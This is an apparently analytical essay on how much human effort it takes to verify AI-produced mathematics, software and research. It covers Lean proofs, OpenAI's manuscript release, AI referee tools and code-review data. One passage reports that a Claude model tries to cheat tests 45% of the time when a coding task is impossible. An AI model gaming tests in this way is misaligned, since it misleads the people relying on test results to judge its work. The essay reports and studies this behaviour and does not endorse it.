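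They argue that machine checking moves work from the first layer, checking the proof, to the second, checking the statement. A referee who reads a proof line by line also notices if the statement is odd, because following the argument requires understanding what it is about. When a kernel checks the proof, somebody has to check the statement separately.

Their argument that no machine can test whether a formal statement matches an informal question goes back to the philosopher James Fetzer. A mechanical test needs a formal version of the question, and someone has to decide whether that version is right. Testing that mechanically needs another formal version, and so on, until a person makes a judgement without a proof. From this and the shortage of specialists, they conclude that nothing can drive the cost of an expert audit towards zero.

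The Riemann case counts against the stronger part of that conclusion. Its main theorem used Mathlib's definition. Alpöge hadn't written that definition, and experts had vetted it before the proof existed. The whole claim is in two of the 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code. Software could confirm that the theorem was the same as Mathlib's, so experts had to do almost no new work to check its faithfulness.

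People had already done that work, but they can spread its cost over many results. If vetting a set of definitions takes *D* hours, *n* results use them, and reading each new statement takes *r* hours, the audit cost per result is

*r* + *D*/*n*.

If *D* = 40 and *r* = 1, auditing a result takes 41 hours when no other result uses its definitions, and 3 hours per result when 20 results share them. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever possible, which makes sense only if audit time can fall.

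Machines can also provide indirect evidence of faithfulness. According to Head Topics, Sutherland checked whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If someone has independently formalized one of these statements, a proof that the two formalizations are equivalent makes an error in either less likely. Fetzer's argument shows that some human judgement must remain, but it doesn't rule out reducing the hours that judgement takes.

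Kallel and El Louadi's argument is stronger for new mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old, and the prospect of a proof attracted experts and spare servers within hours. A result that needs new concepts has no vetted definitions for them, and few people may care enough to read it. Like Naito, Kallel and El Louadi compare the number of outputs with the hours available to review them. OpenAI reported that computing for the August results cost less than $2,000 per problem. At that price, a million dollars would buy at least 500 results, while specialists with 400 hours a year could audit about 10 at 41 hours each, or 133 at 3 hours each. Shared definitions would help a great deal, but specialists still couldn't audit all the results.

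AI systems can't yet be relied on to check whether a formal translation is faithful to the original mathematics. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a Lean user who read those translations said he couldn't find an accurate one.

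### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

A faithful statement and a valid formal proof still don't show that the accompanying paper is correct. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Clay Institute's problems is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution with a Lean version on 8 September 2026. The Hindustan Times describes it as solving a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Lean verification also delayed a related result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who published others the same day but held that one back because the check hadn't finished.

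Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they don't match. Lemma 8.6 in the paper concerns a function *F* on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. The lemma takes the function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is *F*, written *N*⁻¹*F*, and limits how large its derivatives can be. Let ‖*F*‖ₘ be the largest value that *F* or any of its first *m* derivatives reaches. The paper claims that

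‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄,

while the closest theorem in the Lean code has

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅.

The constants *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ depend on *m* but not on *F*. The Lean version needs control of five extra derivatives where the paper needs four, so its result is weaker. The difference comes from an infinite sum in each proof, whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and the inverse fourth power in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in a bound on pressure. The Lean code proves a different inequality there, by a different argument, and includes a quantity that the paper's bound doesn't contain.

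None of this casts doubt on the theorem at the end of the Lean proof, because the code proves it using the weaker estimate instead of the stronger one. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is correct, and they make no claim about whether the paper's argument is right. They show that the Lean code is not evidence for Lemma 8.6 or for the paper's derivation of the pressure bound. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere has to check it in the ordinary way.

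The mismatch arises because an AI system writing a formal proof revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, based on the incorrect factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT found the right factors and returned a correct proof. That would suit someone who cares only about the theorem, but it would mislead anyone who took it as confirmation of the original argument.

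Comparing a paper with its formal version by hand is slow, so checking the paper's argument may take almost as much work as it did before Lean. AI tools can reduce this work. When Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT that they suspected Lemma 8.6, it located the discrepancy in both texts in less than three and a half minutes. But this doesn't show how often a model would miss a mismatch that nobody suspected.

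### How far the theorem on faithful translation reaches

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook picks a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients. It defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which

*p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers, and sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1). It then remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. That is obvious as long as *r* exists. But if the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no *N* and therefore no *r*, and the remark doesn't refer to anything.

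This happens with *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, since *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution. A translator could still write the definition using Mathlib's function for the smallest number in a set. That function returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean takes *N* to be 0 and *r* to be 1, and accepts the proof even though the sentence being translated had no meaning.

A translator would have to determine whether *N* exists to avoid this mistake in every case. Bastounis and colleagues show that when *k* is at least 9, no program can always do this, even one that could solve the halting problem. They also construct harder examples, and conclude that resolving ambiguity in general is harder than the problems at any fixed level of the standard ranking of unsolvable problems.

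This is a worst-case result, like the one about the halting problem. Programmers still prove that particular programs halt, and mathematicians normally show that an object exists before they use it in a paper. The theorem also allows a translator that refuses a text whenever it can't establish that the objects exist. Such a translator would never make this mistake, but it would reject some sound texts, so it could have a miss rate of zero only if it also raised false alarms. Another option is to translate the remark as "if *N* exists, then …", which keeps the author's assumption visible. The same limit applies to a person who follows a fixed procedure, so it isn't specific to AI.

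Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often translations of real texts are unfaithful. Researchers could give specialists formal statements, some with deliberately altered meanings, without showing them how a system produced the statements. They could then record how long the specialists took and what share of the changes they missed. If specialists caught nearly all the changes in an hour or two each, even in new areas of mathematics, the second layer would be a much smaller obstacle than Kallel and El Louadi expect.

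### What formalizing costs now

Flyspeck took more than eleven years, while Alpöge and Claude found and formalized their proof in about six weeks. Anthropic has also produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These projects have no published budgets, so the best available figures are rough. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalization cost $1–2 million, equivalent to about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. The reader compares this with the post's estimate of 132,800 hours, or about 66 working years, to formalize the proof by hand. Enter.co reports that OpenAI's whole Navier–Stokes effort cost $15 million. If both figures are right, formalization accounted for roughly a tenth of the total.

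If formalizing costs a tenth as much as finding the proof, it makes sense for almost any result that people intend to rely on. It also mainly uses computing, which developers can buy more of, rather than specialists' time. But very long proofs may be longer than necessary, and a policy that writes ten times as many lines also gives the checkers more work. Checking the Riemann proof took 28 minutes with one checker and 3 with another, so proofs could get much longer before checking time became a problem.

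A program can only check a proof of a precise statement, and much of what people want from AI systems has no such statement. A proof checker can't determine whether an explanation is clear, a conjecture is worth pursuing, or a new definition captures the right idea. A proof that cryptographic software is secure covers only the attacks included in its definition of security. A claim that a drug works or that a bridge will hold depends on measurements, which deduction can't replace. For financial models and compliance rules, Kallel and El Louadi expect that most of the work is already judging meaning and importance, so a machine that checks the logic would save relatively little.

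## Mathematical proofs that people must read

Many AI-written proofs exist only as ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can check, so someone who knows the subject has to read them. In May 2026 a group of specialists checked and rewrote one such proof in at most two weeks. In October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts at once, far more than the same specialists could read.

### The unit distance counterexample

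In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a finer grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could give more than *n*^(1+*o*(1)) pairs, where *o*(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction has at least *n*^(1+*δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero.

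*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) came out the same day with a checked and shortened proof. The paper has nine authors, though some accounts mention five mathematicians. They had seen the proof beforehand. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI contacted them privately, and the model had solved the problem about two weeks before the announcement. The checking therefore took days or weeks, not hours.

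The number of hours is harder to estimate. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI approached because he knew one of the main tools, writes that it "did not take long" to convince himself. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background in number theory to assess the proof in detail, so not all nine were checking every step. Nine people working eight hours a day for ten days would have spent 720 hours, and the actual total was probably a small fraction of that.

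They also had help that this estimate leaves out. The model wrote the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the exposition. No outside expert saw the original output. A fair account of the effort of verification would include the time spent making the proof readable.

The mathematics was well suited to quick checking. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces these with a sequence of larger and larger number systems. One lemma shows that any such system with enough elements of absolute value 1 gives a set of points with many unit distances. Another shows that there are enough of these elements. Theorems that specialists have used for decades imply that suitable number systems exist. Readers had to check two short arguments and confirm that the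 old theorems applied.

Victor Wang, one of the nine, says verification went relatively smoothly because the whole argument fits in a few pages when written for someone with a graduate course or two in the subject. He thinks a somewhat longer proof might have been trickier to verify, since people may have been less willing to check the details. Length can therefore make verification harder both by adding hours for each reader and by reducing the number of people who volunteer.

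The proof was short partly because the checkers had shortened it. The model's version required controlling many prime numbers at once, and Will Sawin noticed after reading it that one prime was enough. Simplifying the proof took specialist time but saves time for every later reader.

Later work supports the readers' verdict. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that assumes two published theorems the proof cites. A separate Lean version of roughly 33,000 lines assumes the same two theorems.

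Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading and thinking about the AI's. If she is right, checking may not be much easier than producing. But her comparison assumes that somebody had already told them to look for a counterexample and had picked people from the right field. Jacob Tsimerman, also an author, had briefly tried to build one and made no progress. The experts also spent time simplifying and generalising the proof, so Litt's quick verdict is better evidence of what checking alone required.

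A counterexample can be even easier to check than this one. In July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude. It is an explicit set of polynomial formulas in three variables, and checking it means calculating one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that others verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript, produced by Claude under his direction, on a question about the six-dimensional sphere that dates from 1947. In November, experts considered its construction plausible but were still examining it, even though someone had written a Lean version. Each of the three results concerns a single well-known problem, so the difference in how long checking has taken is probably due more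 to the length and difficulty of the arguments than to a lack of interest.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each covering one problem or a few closely related ones. Liu reports that the manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems and listed no human authors.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) quotes the repository's statement that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs and that some of the others "could have issues". Liu says about half the release was unverified when it came out. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports 162 machine-verified papers. That number probably refers to families, since 162 is 44% of the 372 families but only 22% of the 722 manuscripts.

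Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These 17 are 2.4% of the release, but that figure doesn't show how many manuscripts have mistakes, because nobody knows how many had been read carefully by then. If people had read one manuscript in ten closely, almost a quarter of those they read would have been withdrawn or revised.

If 42% of the families have Lean proofs, about 216 don't. Giving each of those families as many readers as the unit distance proof had would take more than 1,900 reader assignments. If one specialist could instead fully check a family in 100 hours, the total would be 21,600 hours, or 54 years for someone who can spare 400 hours a year. The 100 hours is a guess, and it may be low for the longer papers. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looked at 38 of the families and found that some manuscripts are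 170 to 200 pages long.

Several people have complained that the papers are hard to read. DeMillo and Lipton call them dense and unreadable, and say that mathematicians have to spend days on the definitions before they can audit a proof. They give no hours or examples to support this, and they have argued since 1979 that a proof counts for little until people have read, criticised and reused it. Xie's account is stronger evidence because Xie likes the release, calling it a "treasure mine" of ideas, but still reports arguments with nested limits and many parameters, in which readers may have to follow references across many sections to find the main idea.

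*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares the size of proofs with and without their intermediate claims in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects. An intermediate claim usually shortens a proof, because the author can prove it once and use it several times. But 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of the proofs in Mathlib. These are formal proofs, so the result doesn't show how long people need to read the manuscripts, but it does suggest that the systems aren't under much pressure to leave out unnecessary steps.

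#### Papers that depend on other papers

Some of the manuscripts also rely on others in the release that nobody has verified. Suppose a paper's own argument has a 90% chance of being right, and it uses results from two other papers that each have the same chance. If the chances are independent, there is about a 73% chance that the paper's conclusion is fully proved, and a reader who wants to be sure has to check three papers. A paper that supports ten others needs checking only once, so the work doesn't triple across the whole release. But a specialist can't verify a family of manuscripts by reading only that family, and the supporting paper may be in a different field.

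Other people soon build on these results. Xie used a lemma from one family to prove a new lower bound on circuit size, so anyone who checks the new theorem must also consider the lemma.

#### Judging a paper without knowing its author

Referees get some of their information from outside the proof. Hadari and Koberda point out in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) that a paper used to be evidence that its author understood the subject. In late September a journal asked one of them for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author, and he came to suspect that AI had written all of it. The paper disclosed some AI help, but too vaguely for him to tell whether the author had gone through it line by line.

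This affects how much work checking takes, because a referee who trusts an author's judgement can skim the routine parts and concentrate on the new idea. The author has already done some of the checking by drawing on tacit knowledge. Without that trust, the referee has to read the routine parts closely too, or accept missing more errors.

Checking who deserves credit takes a different kind of expertise. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, experts spent days on the nearly 250-page paper. Scientific American reports that they said two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from the literature without proper citation. The Lean proofs didn't help with this, because a proof checker can't determine who had an idea first.

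#### Status in late November

Seven weeks after the manuscript's release, Hadari and Koberda still described its contribution to knowledge as subject to the verification and correction of individual results. At least one claim, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, no longer depends on anyone reading the manuscript. It follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which has had a machine-checked proof since November. The manuscript's own argument for the claim could still be wrong.

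### How many attempts survive expert grading

The October release shows only what OpenAI chose to publish. Two earlier exercises say more about how many attempts fail.

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten lemmas from their current research. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. Liu reports that about five of the solutions counted as correct after that review. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes, checks and revises its own proofs, had six solutions accepted by a majority of the assessors. Google DeepMind also tried Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's problems, and it solved four open ones on its own.

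The share of sound attempts has a large effect on the work per useful result. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider an AI filter that screens proofs before people read them. If a share *p* of the proofs are sound, and the filter has miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the average number of proofs that people must read for each sound one they receive is

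1 + (1 − *p*)*m* / (*p*(1 − *f*)).

The table shows this for a case like First Proof, where half the attempts are sound, and for a case where only 4 in 700 are. The second row is calculated as if the system submits a proof for every problem, so it is an upper bound for a system that sometimes admits failure.

| Share of attempts that are sound | No filter | Filter misses 42% of flawed proofs | Filter misses 10% |
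|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 in 700 | 175 | 78 | 19 |

*Both filters reject 5% of sound proofs.*

Harder problems can therefore increase the time people spend finding a sound proof, even if each proof takes the same time to read. Some failures are quick to spot, so 175 readings needn't take 175 times as long as one. But a system that checks its own work, as Aletheia does, will tend to remove the obvious failures before people read the proofs.

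OpenAI's October figures reflect a filter of this kind. About 4,000 attempted problems led to 372 published families, so fewer than one problem in ten produced anything that OpenAI released. Outsiders don't know how many flawed arguments passed the filter in the families without Lean proofs.

### AI referees

OSVerify, the filter that Nie and colleagues built, relies on the same idea as critiques, that confirming an error is easier than finding one. It works in two stages:

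- **Proposing errors.** A model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits those parts again. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part, with the full text available throughout. Two rounds of splitting give seven texts to search, and most of the benefit comes by that point.
- **Validating errors.** A second model takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this several times for each error.

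OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and increases the miss rate.

Nie and colleagues tested this with deliberately weak models, to imitate a referee who couldn't have solved the problems. They compared it with the simpler method of asking a model for 16 verdicts on the whole proof and counting the votes. The table gives each method's miss rate when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the sound proofs.

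| Set of proofs | Flawed / sound | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 58 / 50 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 / 37 | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 / 35 | 64% | 42% | 38% |

Adding more votes eventually stopped helping, so splitting up the search helped in a way that repeating the same check couldn't. But the filter would still pass more than a third of the flawed research proofs on to human readers.

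The false-alarm rates are uncertain because FirstProof-Eval has only 35 sound proofs. A 5% limit allows one false rejection, and one rejection in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Nie and colleagues also set the thresholds using the same proofs they used to measure performance, so the rate on new papers could be higher.

Long papers make false alarms more likely, because a single wrongly confirmed error is enough for rejection. If the search proposes 200 imaginary errors in a sound paper, and the validator has an independent 0.5% chance of accepting each one, the chance that it accepts at least one is 63%. To keep false alarms at a fixed rate as papers get longer, the validator has to become more accurate or someone has to check more of its reports.

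A smaller test shows the same trade-off. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10. An agent that checked step by step rejected all 10 but also failed to verify 3 valid proofs, about a quarter of the valid ones if the other 11 were all valid. The 2 invalid proofs that the first model missed presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form, and it lacked the knowledge to recognise the facts as false.

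#### Mistakes in eleven preprints

OSVerify's developers ran it with stronger models on real papers. They report that in each of eleven OpenAI preprints it found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, says that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions survived revision. So the reports count as false alarms if the evaluator only wants to know whether the theorems are true, but not if the evaluator wants to reuse the arguments, which needed the corrections.

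The second example comes from a paper that Liu co-wrote on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of review by three AI systems found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on an older OpenAI model than the one used in those reviews, found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. If each earlier review had independently had a 20% chance of finding the error, there would have been a 93% chance that at least one of the twelve found it. Either the error was much harder to find than a 20% chance implies, or the reviewers tended to miss the same things. Either way, twelve clean reviews were much weaker evidence that the draft was correct than they seemed.

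Liu estimates that checking a paper with OSVerify takes one to five hours of running time and less than a tenth of a weekly subscription allowance. That would cost far less than a specialist's time, but a specialist still has to read the reports. Liu counts the confirmed mistakes but doesn't say how many of the tool's other reports were wrong. If a review reported one real mistake and four false ones, and an expert needed two hours to check each, the review would take ten hours of expert time. Independent testers could measure this by giving the tool both sound and flawed papers and recording every report that experts had to examine.

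### Causes of the cost and biases in the evidence

Checking the unit distance proof mainly required expertise, so OpenAI chose people who already knew the tools. The proof was short, its key ideas were in the literature, and it relied on long-established theorems. Checking it took modest effort, even though many mathematicians had tried and failed to find a proof themselves. A wide gap in the ability to find a proof therefore doesn't necessarily make the proof laborious to check.

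In October there were enough results to overwhelm reviewers, and their length and interdependence made each one take more work to check. Expertise was scarcer too, because the release covered seventeen branches of mathematics and few people can judge papers in more than one or two. In the study of Erdős's problems, the rarity of successes could have added more to the work of checking than any property of an individual proof. The evidence about tacit knowledge is the weakest, since it consists mostly of mathematicians describing how they read.

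These cases can't show how fast verification cost rises with capability, because they aren't a random sample. OpenAI announced the unit distance result after experts had privately confirmed it, and Wood warns that the public doesn't see every case in which an AI system's claimed proof was wrong. The problem's fame also helped attract nine capable readers, whereas a correct proof of an obscure lemma might go years without one. Xie's 38 families are biased in the same direction, because Xie picked them for the prominence of their problems.

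Publicity about the October release probably biases the evidence the other way. A sign error makes news, but a specialist who reads a manuscript in two days and finds nothing wrong has little reason to write about it. OSVerify's developers, by contrast, had good reason to present the papers on which it did well.

A random sample of the October families would avoid most of these problems. Specialists could read manuscripts with and without Lean proofs, not knowing which were which, and record their hours and verdicts. Researchers could then calculate the false-alarm rate for expert reading from how often the specialists rejected main theorems that Lean had confirmed, and the miss rate from how often they overlooked planted errors.

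## Review of AI-written software and research

A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether an experiment gives the same numbers when rerun, but people still have to judge whether the code will be easy to change in two years or whether the experiment was a sensible way to answer the question. Most software and research needs both kinds of review. Some organisations now have records of how human review changed when AI multiplied the amount of work.

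### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Developers usually propose a change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the main version. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

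| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

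People still did more reviewing in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that got a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read carefully before approving without comment, but the pattern suggests that they had little spare capacity for detailed reviews.

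AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The times include waiting, so they don't measure how many hours reviewers worked.

Careful review had not returned to its earlier speed by 2026. Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved because fewer pull requests went through careful review. The company therefore kept up mainly by having people check a smaller share of the changes, while AI reviewers covered more. This is a real saving only if the AI reviewers miss no more flaws than people would have, and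 the company's records don't contain that comparison.

### Reverts as a measure of quality

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert it, which means undoing it. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that it is a weak measure. A revert happens only if someone notices the flaw and decides to undo the change:

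revert rate = share flawed × share of flaws noticed × share of noticed flaws that developers undo.

If 4% of changes are flawed, and people notice half of the flaws and undo half of those they notice, the revert rate is 1%. If 8% are flawed but people notice only a quarter of the flaws, and still undo half of those, the revert rate is also 1%. With fewer people reading the code, it is quite plausible that they notice a smaller share of the flaws. The merge rate has a similar problem, because more lenient review will let more flawed changes through.

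Developers can also repair a flaw with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the week after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. That looks more like busy authors than faulty code. But the comparison leaves out fixes by other people and flaws that took more than two weeks to surface.

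### Review in open-source projects

This company paid for unlimited AI use and wanted the experiment to succeed, so its experience may not be typical. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a 2026 study of pull requests from five AI agents in public code repositories, found that the agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, and suggests that their narrower scope may be the reason. But four of the five agents drew more comments per pull request than people did. Pull requests can therefore merge faster even when they get closer attention, at least on small tasks.

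*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and these got less scrutiny than changes from core members. We would expect the reverse if reviewers focused on the changes most likely to contain mistakes.

Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organisations with AI projects. Throughout the period, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors cause it. Among the contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% at the start of 2024, before these tools were in use, to below 30%, or to about 40% when counting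 only repositories that stayed active throughout. Some of the difference between this group and everyone else therefore predates the tools.

### From written code to released software

If checking and other human work limit how much software gets finished, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) with data on more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) gives different figures, 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, but they also show code increasing much more than releases.

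Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not at all easily. In the standard formula, with equal weights chosen here for illustration,

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and both start at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 increases output by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%, whereas doubling human effort as well as raising *A* to 2.8 would more than double it.

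But human effort here includes deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and preparing a release, so verification is only part of the bottleneck. The study also found more new apps in the main app stores but no rise in total usage, which may mean that people didn't want more apps. So the gap between code and releases is consistent with checking that takes a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how much.

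### What passing tests establishes

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, came to 535,496 lines in 11 days with one supervising engineer. An engineer reading for ten hours a day would have had to cover about 81 lines a minute to read all of it in that time. Nobody can review code properly at that speed, so confidence in the port has to come mostly from running it.

A port is easier to verify than a new program because the original program already defines what the port should do. Developers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. They can also reuse tests that people wrote for the original over many years, so much of the verification work is already done. A new program has no original to compare it with, so somebody first has to decide what it should do.

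Even for a port, the tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. They may miss a slow memory leak, a security hole or a crash under unusual load, and they don't show whether people can understand the new code well enough to maintain it. The 11 days therefore don't include all the work of verification, since users and maintainers keep finding bugs after a release.

Tests can also be wrong. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of programming problems that use tests to decide whether a model's solution is correct. It found tests that rejected correct solutions or were broken in other ways. Such faults matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of problems have a test that rejects everything. If 60% of a model's solutions are correct, about 7% of its rejected solutions are correct. That share rises to about 71% if 98% of its solutions are correct. An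 expert who investigates the rejections will then mostly find mistakes in the tests, so a wider capability gap makes the tests more work to maintain.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied the opposite error, in which code passes the tests but the project's maintainers wouldn't merge it. Maintainers also care whether a change fits the rest of the program, repeats existing code or leaves out documentation. If these are the reasons for refusing, the tests work as intended but cover only part of what maintainers review. A company that treats a pass as approval saves the maintainers' time by skipping the checks that only they made.

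A model may also try to pass the tests without doing the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time when a coding task is impossible. An impossible task has no honest solution, so the rate on ordinary work is probably much lower. But the figure shows that a pass is weakest as evidence on tasks the model can't do, which is where evaluators most need the test to catch a failure.

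### Two research papers and the experts who rejected them

Research usually has no test suite. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams who had written papers for the NeurIPS conference but not yet made them public. The researchers gave AI agents the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing for experiments. The two teams then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

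The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and one script could reproduce all the results. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The paper that scored 1 was about how to detect that a prediction model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data when nobody yet knows the right answers. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer called this "proof by example". He also thought the agent's recommended alternative copied earlier work. That alternative scored 0.76 on artificial data but 0.60 on real data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

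The other paper was about whether people could control a language model's personality by adjusting separate traits in its weights. The agent chose five traits, such as cheerfulness and formality, without a principled reason. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured success mostly by counting words typical of that trait. The reviewer pointed out that this could be circular, since the model may have learned only some vocabulary.

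Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because grading at this depth takes experts days. Judging each paper therefore took a substantial fraction of the six days the agent had needed to produce it. Leike's figure for an ordinary NeurIPS review, by contrast, was three hours. Before grading, the reviewers had also spent months working on the same questions, and the agents had rewritten their papers because the first versions were incomprehensible. Rejecting a paper is easier than accepting one, because one fatal flaw is enough, so a good paper might have taken longer.

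### Whether the reviewers used tacit knowledge

The rejections could reflect tacit knowledge, with experts recognising bad research in ways they can't fully explain. That would fit Zhang's study of social science, summarised in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026). Zhang sorts research tasks by how far people can reduce them to explicit steps, and concludes that AI agents do well at speed and coverage but struggle with original theory and tacit knowledge of a field.

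However, the reviewers could explain most of their objections, and AI reviewers raised many of the same ones. One AI review described the personality traits as "hand-picked", and another noted that six failed signals don't show that every signal will fail. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Much of what the experts knew could therefore be stated explicitly.

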